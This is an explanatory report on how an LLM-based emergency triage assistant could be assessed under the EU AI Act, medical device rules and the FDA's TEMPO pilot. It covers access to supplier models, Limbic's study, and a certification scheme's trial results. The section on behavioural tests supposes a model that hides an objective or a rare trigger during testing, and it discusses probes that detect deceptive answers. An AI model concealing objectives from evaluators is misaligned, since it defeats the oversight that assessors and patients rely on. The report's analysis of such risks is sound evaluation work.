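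The triage assistant could not take part in FDA's TEMPO pilot. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot accepts only devices for supervised outpatient treatment of listed conditions and excludes those that could pose a serious risk to patients.

Participants that depend on another company's model still face updates they didn't choose. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract can fix the model version and require notice of changes. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could file confidential information that device makers could refer to, including details of their models and commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency recognises that suppliers have little incentive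 to disclose much.

The best public evidence from a TEMPO participant comes from Limbic, whose product Unpacked provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with depression. Software around the foundation model screens each message from the patient, builds the prompt and checks the reply before the patient hears it. In a randomised study with 227 volunteers, clinicians rated the quality of sessions without knowing who or what had led them. Giese reports average scores of 4.5 for language models with Limbic's software and 3.2 for the same models alone. Limbic tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, whose scores varied when they were used alone but were similar with the software.

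Giese suggests that such a result could support a change control plan for replacing the model, though Limbic has not published such a plan. The study supports the design because it treats the foundation model as a part that will change. But it compared the quality of single sessions with volunteers who reported no risk of harming themselves, and 227 sessions spread over human therapists and several models are too few to reveal a rare dangerous reply. After a change of model, patients would depend even more on the surrounding checks. The check for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse had an F1 score of 0.69, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms; a perfect detector would score 1.

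Limbic has also analysed 19,674 conversations that users had with earlier products. A language model scored all of them, and clinicians independently scored 128. Even if the clinicians had found no dangerous replies in those 128, the share of all conversations containing one could still have been as high as 2.3%.

In its list of information for TEMPO applicants, the FDA asks for monitoring and for reports of new risks. The list has no item on what a manufacturer will do when its supplier changes or withdraws the model.

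## What assessors must see, and how they reach a decision

The company that supplies a foundation model decides when to change it and how much to tell outsiders about it. The manufacturer of the triage assistant can give its notified body the prompt, the protocol and every test result, but not the text the model was trained on, because the manufacturer has never seen it.

### What the law lets an assessor examine

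The European Commission's online copy of *Annex VII* of the AI Act sets out the powers of the assessor, called a notified body. The notified body starts with the technical documentation. Where its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may ask for further evidence or tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means. The Omnibus applies these powers to products under Section A of Annex I, so they cover the triage assistant.

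For a product built on a rented model, the duty to test is the most useful of these, because the notified body needs only its own set of notes and a working copy of the assistant. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that the association's members may need independent, well-documented datasets as well as the manufacturer's data.

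The rights to see the data and the model are much less useful here. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because nobody could read through a training set of that size, and inspecting billions of parameters wouldn't show whether the assistant recognises heart attacks. But some narrow questions do require access, such as whether the training data contained the test notes. A search of the data could show this, but only the supplier can run it.

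Annex VII also requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again if the training data fail the requirements. The triage assistant's manufacturer can't retrain a rented model, so it would have to find another supplier. It might argue that it only wrote prompts, and that Article 10 applies only to test data when developing a system involves no training. But Article 10 could also be read as counting the supplier's training as part of the development. A manufacturer should settle this with its notified body before signing a contract for a model.

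### What suppliers must tell product makers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers must also publish a summary of the training content. Because they may protect trade secrets, a product maker may learn that the data include licensed medical text without learning which texts. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, and national authorities can request a fuller version, but Article 53 does not give notified bodies that right.

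Article 25 goes further for high-risk products by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. When the European Union passed the Omnibus, it explicitly named AI models in this duty and made breaches punishable by fines. The duty starts to apply with the other high-risk rules.

Article 25 doesn't list what such an agreement must contain. A useful one for the triage assistant would fix the model version, require notice of changes, and oblige the supplier to search its training data for the test notes. A small manufacturer may struggle to get these terms from a company with thousands of other customers. The article also doesn't oblige a supplier to sell its model for high-risk uses.

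Anyone who turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, as a hospital would if it set up a general chatbot to triage patients. The chatbot's original provider must then give the hospital documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, a restriction many providers will presumably add to their terms of use.

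Even when everyone complies, the supplier can keep the training texts, the parameters and its unpublished test results secret from both the manufacturer and the assessor.

### Master files, sealed computers and shared assessments

In the United States, the FDA's proposed master files would let a supplier give the agency confidential information without the supplier's customers seeing it. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares them to the files of companies that make gel capsules for drugs. The capsule maker doesn't want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs to know it to assess the drug.

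According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failure modes, its results on healthcare benchmarks, its performance for subgroups, and whether audit logs are available. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. A reviewer of the triage assistant might learn from it that the model does worse on notes about very old patients, and could then ask the manufacturer for more tests on that group.

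This would be harder to copy in Europe because there is no single reviewer, so a supplier would have to trust dozens of competing notified bodies with its secrets. The AI Office could instead hold the supplier's files and answer the notified bodies' questions, since Article 53 already entitles it to much of the same information.

A supplier could also let assessors run programs on the model without letting them copy it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose doing this in a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps its contents sealed while a program runs on them. The assessor would see the results but not the parameters or the training data. Both sides would agree beforehand on how much computing the assessor could use, for example one day on one high-end AI chip, and the assessor would publish the outcome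 even if the supplier's claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider this feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for those above about 400 billion.

Another way to save work is to assess the model once and reuse the result for every product that uses it. In smart card certification, one laboratory evaluates the chip, and the laboratory that evaluates the finished card builds on its report. For a foundation model, the shared report could cover facts that hold in any product, such as how the supplier controls changes or whether certain test notes were in the training data. It could not provide the triage assistant's failure rate, and it would apply only to one dated version of the model.

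### Whether tests of behaviour are enough

Seth and Sankarapu want access to the inside of models because they believe that ordinary tests can't support some of the claims regulators care about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and lacks catastrophic capabilities.
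2. Evaluators mostly observe what a model outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. Passing such tests therefore can't show that the objective is absent.

The first premise is the weakest for product certification. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws and frameworks but checked only four against the primary text. Their main European example is Article 55, which covers the most powerful foundation models, whereas the triage assistant has to meet Articles 9 to 15. They mention Article 14, which requires that a human overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, and they correctly object that nobody has defined how faithful an explanation must be. But a nurse can interpret a proposal well enough if the stated reasons match the note and support the category, and a laboratory can test both conditions.

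The third premise is hard to dispute, and the conclusion follows for claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for assessing bias, robustness and narrow capabilities.

Under the FDA's discussion paper, as Covington summarises it, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not the foundation model itself. The argument for this is that a wrong category on the screen harms the patient whatever happened inside the model, and that a laboratory can count these errors without explaining why they occurred.

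This reasoning assumes that the product behaves in the test as it will in the hospital. Shadow deployment makes the assumption much safer, because the live notes contain no sign that staff can't see the proposals. But it would probably still miss a rare trigger. If the model chose category 5 whenever a note contained a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 notes, a test on 3,000 notes would have a 97% chance of not including it.

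The two sides are therefore right about different claims:

| Claim about the triage assistant | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| It under-triages at most 1% of urgent patients like those tested | Tests of the finished product |
| Its under-triage rates for men and women differ by less than a stated margin | The same tests with larger samples |
| The screen never shows a category outside the permitted five | Inspection of the code, or a proof |
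| The supplier did not train the model on the test notes | A search of the training data |
| The model contains no hidden trigger | No current method settles this, though evidence from inside the model can raise or lower suspicion |

Evidence from inside the model might come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values as the model runs. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deceptive answers may be rare, in which case most flagged answers would be honest. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag about 95 deceptive answers and nearly 10,000 honest ones in every million answers.

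A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu call this kind of objection the strongest to their proposal. They would therefore combine the probe with two checks: altering parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. They concede that these methods are not mature enough to close the gap on their own.

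For the triage assistant, a rule that the model may raise the urgency of the nurse's category but never lower it would protect better against a hidden trigger. Seth and Sankarapu object that such safeguards limit the risk only while they work. But this one is a few lines of code, which an assessor can check far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

### The scheme of Bena and colleagues

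Once the assessor has the evidence, somebody has to decide whether it is enough. The most detailed proposal for language model products comes from Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026). They divide these products into three types by what the model does:

- **Standalone:** a person reads the model's output directly, as with a chatbot.
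- **Artifact generation:** the model writes something that another program uses, such as code.
- **Decision-making:** the model chooses among possible actions, and its choice drives the application.

The triage assistant mostly belongs to the decision-making type, although the reasons it writes for the nurse are more like a chatbot's output.

Bena and colleagues identify five gaps in current assessments and design the scheme around them:

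| Gap | Problem | Response in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Suppliers keep training data and model internals secret | Record every check in the certificate; leave out secret stages or assess them from documents |
| Neglected properties | Most tests measure accuracy and performance | Certify properties such as security and fairness |
| Unclear definitions | "Robustness" may refer to typos, attacks or the quality of generated code | Define each property by the steps that verify it |
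| Unreliable methods | Labelling takes people a long time, simple metrics miss the meaning, and automated graders need assessment themselves | Tie each property to its own checks |
| Output only | Testers ignore how developers trained and adapted the model | Cover pre-training, adaptation, use and the effect of the output |

A certification authority first writes a plan that connects the property, the product and the evidence in a hypergraph. Each point in the hypergraph is a verification step, which names a part of the product and what the laboratory should do to it. An arrow can join several points to several others, instead of only one to another as in an ordinary graph, so the authority can require, for example, three checks to succeed before the next one begins. Rules called guards select the next arrow based on the evidence from a step.

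One example is a model that writes server configuration files. The laboratory asks for a service that stays available when a machine fails. If the model's file starts several copies of the service, the laboratory checks how traffic reaches them. If the file uses an automatic load balancer instead, the laboratory checks that it sets a minimum and maximum number of copies. Both designs are acceptable, and nobody knows beforehand which one the model will produce. Similarly, the triage assistant might respond to an ambiguous note with a category or with "unable to propose". If it gave a category, the laboratory would compare it with the doctors' category. If it answered "unable to propose", the laboratory would check that the screen tells the nurse to triage by hand.

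An accredited laboratory then follows the plan's arrows, collects evidence, and removes the branches where a step failed or never ran. The product passes if at least one complete path leads to the final assessment. The signed certificate contains the original plan and the paths the laboratory verified, so a hospital could see what the laboratory did.

Defining a property by its checks removes the ambiguity within one certificate. But two authorities could define "robustness" by different checks, so the word would mean different things on their certificates. The scheme also doesn't solve the problem of secret training data, because the authority can leave that stage out.

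### The trial on a cloud-security application

Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that checks the security of cloud systems, using models they ran on their own server. The application has one module of each type. None of the three hypergraphs they show for the trial includes a step on pre-training, so the trial provides little evidence about the access problem.

The decision-making module selects the most relevant security checks from a list. The researchers gave it the same list in two different orders and measured

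order bias = 1 − (checks selected both times / checks selected each time)

A value of 0 means identical selections, and 1 means no overlap. The module selected 3 to 15 entries from lists of 10 to 100. A module that ignored the content and picked *m* of *n* entries at random would have an expected bias of 1 − *m*/*n*. The last row applies this formula to the combinations of *m* and *n* in the trial.

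| Model | Average bias | Lists of up to 25 | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Random selection | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The smallest model was the most consistent, while DeepSeek-R1 did barely better than chance. Order may not be the only cause of the inconsistency, because the lists contained many checks that suit any cloud system, and a model might have selected different ones even if the order had stayed the same. The formula counts that variation as order bias too.

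The scheme leaves it to the authority to set a maximum for bias. If the authority sets none, the product can get a certificate whatever the result. Bena and colleagues give the example of a certificate for the module with Mistral Large that records a bias of 0.640.

The standalone module explains the results of the security checks to people who aren't experts. Its explanations had to be readable by a student in the last year of high school, according to two readability formulas. The module had five attempts at each explanation and needed only one to pass, but it failed at all four levels of detail in the prompt because it used too many unfamiliar words.

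The artifact-generation module writes configuration files, which had to contain three security settings. Here too, one secure file in ten attempts was enough to pass. Qwen3-Coder wrote only secure files. The older Code Llama passed with two of the four prompts, although only 40% of its files were secure with one of them and 10% with the other.

A rule that accepts the best of several attempts makes sense if the product itself generates several answers and reliably picks the best. Otherwise it is far too lenient, because a module that writes a secure file 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing with ten attempts. For the triage assistant, the guard should set a limit on the failure rate in single runs.

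Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the certification authority must define the complete set of acceptable behaviours by hand, which is a heavy burden. They plan to develop templates and partly automate the work. A template for emergency triage would be a good test, because doctors would have to agree on its contents.

### A checklist or a safety argument

Suppose a scheme tests the triage assistant on 3,000 urgent patients, including 450 over the age of 80. The scheme requires 95% confidence that the under-triage rate is below 2% overall and below 3% for patients over 80. The assistant under-triages 30 patients in total, which gives an upper limit of about 1.4% and meets the overall requirement. Eight of the 30 are over 80, which gives an upper limit of 3.2% for that group, so the assistant fails the second requirement. If it had under-triaged seven patients over 80, the upper limit would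 have been 2.9% and it would have met both.

The assistant fails if assessors use a checklist. Any two assessors would reach the same verdict, and the manufacturer can't argue for a different one. But a product that missed the limit by one patient gets the same result as one that missed it by fifty, and the checklist doesn't show what the manufacturer could do next. It also doesn't cover hazards that its writers didn't think of.

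A safety argument, often called a safety case, starts from a claim such as "the assistant is acceptably safe for adults in departments where a trained nurse reviews every proposal". The manufacturer breaks this into smaller claims and links each to evidence. The result for the over-80s undermines one of the smaller claims, and everyone can see what depends on it. The manufacturer could then exclude patients over 80 by checking the age field, or stop the software from proposing category 4 or 5 for them and test the new version. It could also test the same version on a larger, new sample of patients over 80, if the scheme allows a second attempt and accounts for it in the statistics.

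A less honest manufacturer could argue that 3.2% is nearly 3% and that nurses will catch the difference. The main weakness of safety arguments is that the people who write them usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

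A good scheme would set limits in advance that no argument could override, and require an argument for everything a limit can't capture, such as why the test patients resemble those of the hospitals that will buy the product. If the assistant failed for patients over 80, the notified body could still certify it for younger adults, because the Medical Devices Regulation allows it to restrict a device to certain groups of patients. Nurses would triage the older patients without the assistant, as they do today. In the scheme of Bena and colleagues, the authority could write a guard so that a failure in one subgroup leads to a check that the software refuses those patients.

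### Who is competent to assess

The Omnibus doesn't give the number of designated bodies. A total would be a poor measure of the capacity for triage assistants anyway, because there are 11 designation codes for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for AI technologies. Capacity depends on how many bodies hold both of the codes that the assistant requires. If the assistant also used tools to carry out tasks on its own, it might need a body with the code for agentic AI.

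To speed up designation, the Omnibus lets a body apply once for all the sectoral laws under which it already works. The body can combine this application with its application under a sectoral law where that law provides for it. This reduces paperwork but doesn't increase the number of people who can test a language model.

A testing laboratory normally shows its competence through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation covers specific kinds of test, so being accredited to measure lead in toys is no evidence that a laboratory can measure under-triage. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a document on applying such standards to AI, lists software engineering, data quality and metrics among the technical challenges. For the triage assistant, the laboratory would need emergency doctors, statisticians, security testers and people who can run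 simulated shifts with nurses.

Doctors' time is likely to be the bottleneck. If ten manufacturers each need an initial test and two more for model updates, with 3,000 notes per test, and three doctors again spend five minutes each on every note, the work would take 22,500 hours, or about 14 doctors working full time for a year. A shared secret test set would greatly reduce this, because the doctors would have to categorise each note only once.

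### Who pays, and how assessors stay independent

The provider pays for the assessment, and Article 31 of the AI Act is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of its competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the product. Its managers and assessors may not help design, or sell advice about, the systems they assess. AIUC, which helps companies close the gaps in their evidence and then tests their agents, could not work that way as a notified body.

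These rules don't stop a manufacturer from choosing the body it expects to be most lenient. The Omnibus contains a better arrangement for a small group of products. When one company makes both the foundation model and a high-risk system that needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body, but the body acts on behalf of the Commission.

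This arrangement could apply to a company that uses its own model to infer callers' emotions from their voices. It excludes medical devices, so the triage assistant's manufacturer would choose its own assessor even if it had also built the model. Extending the arrangement to medical devices would remove the assessor's incentive to please the manufacturer, but the Commission would have to know which assessors are competent and might itself cause delays.

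A manufacturer could also apply to one notified body after another. Under Annex VII, applicants must declare that they have not lodged the same application elsewhere, and the medical device rules require them to disclose earlier refusals. If another body has already refused the triage assistant, the notified body should ask for the failed test results and count them as evidence.
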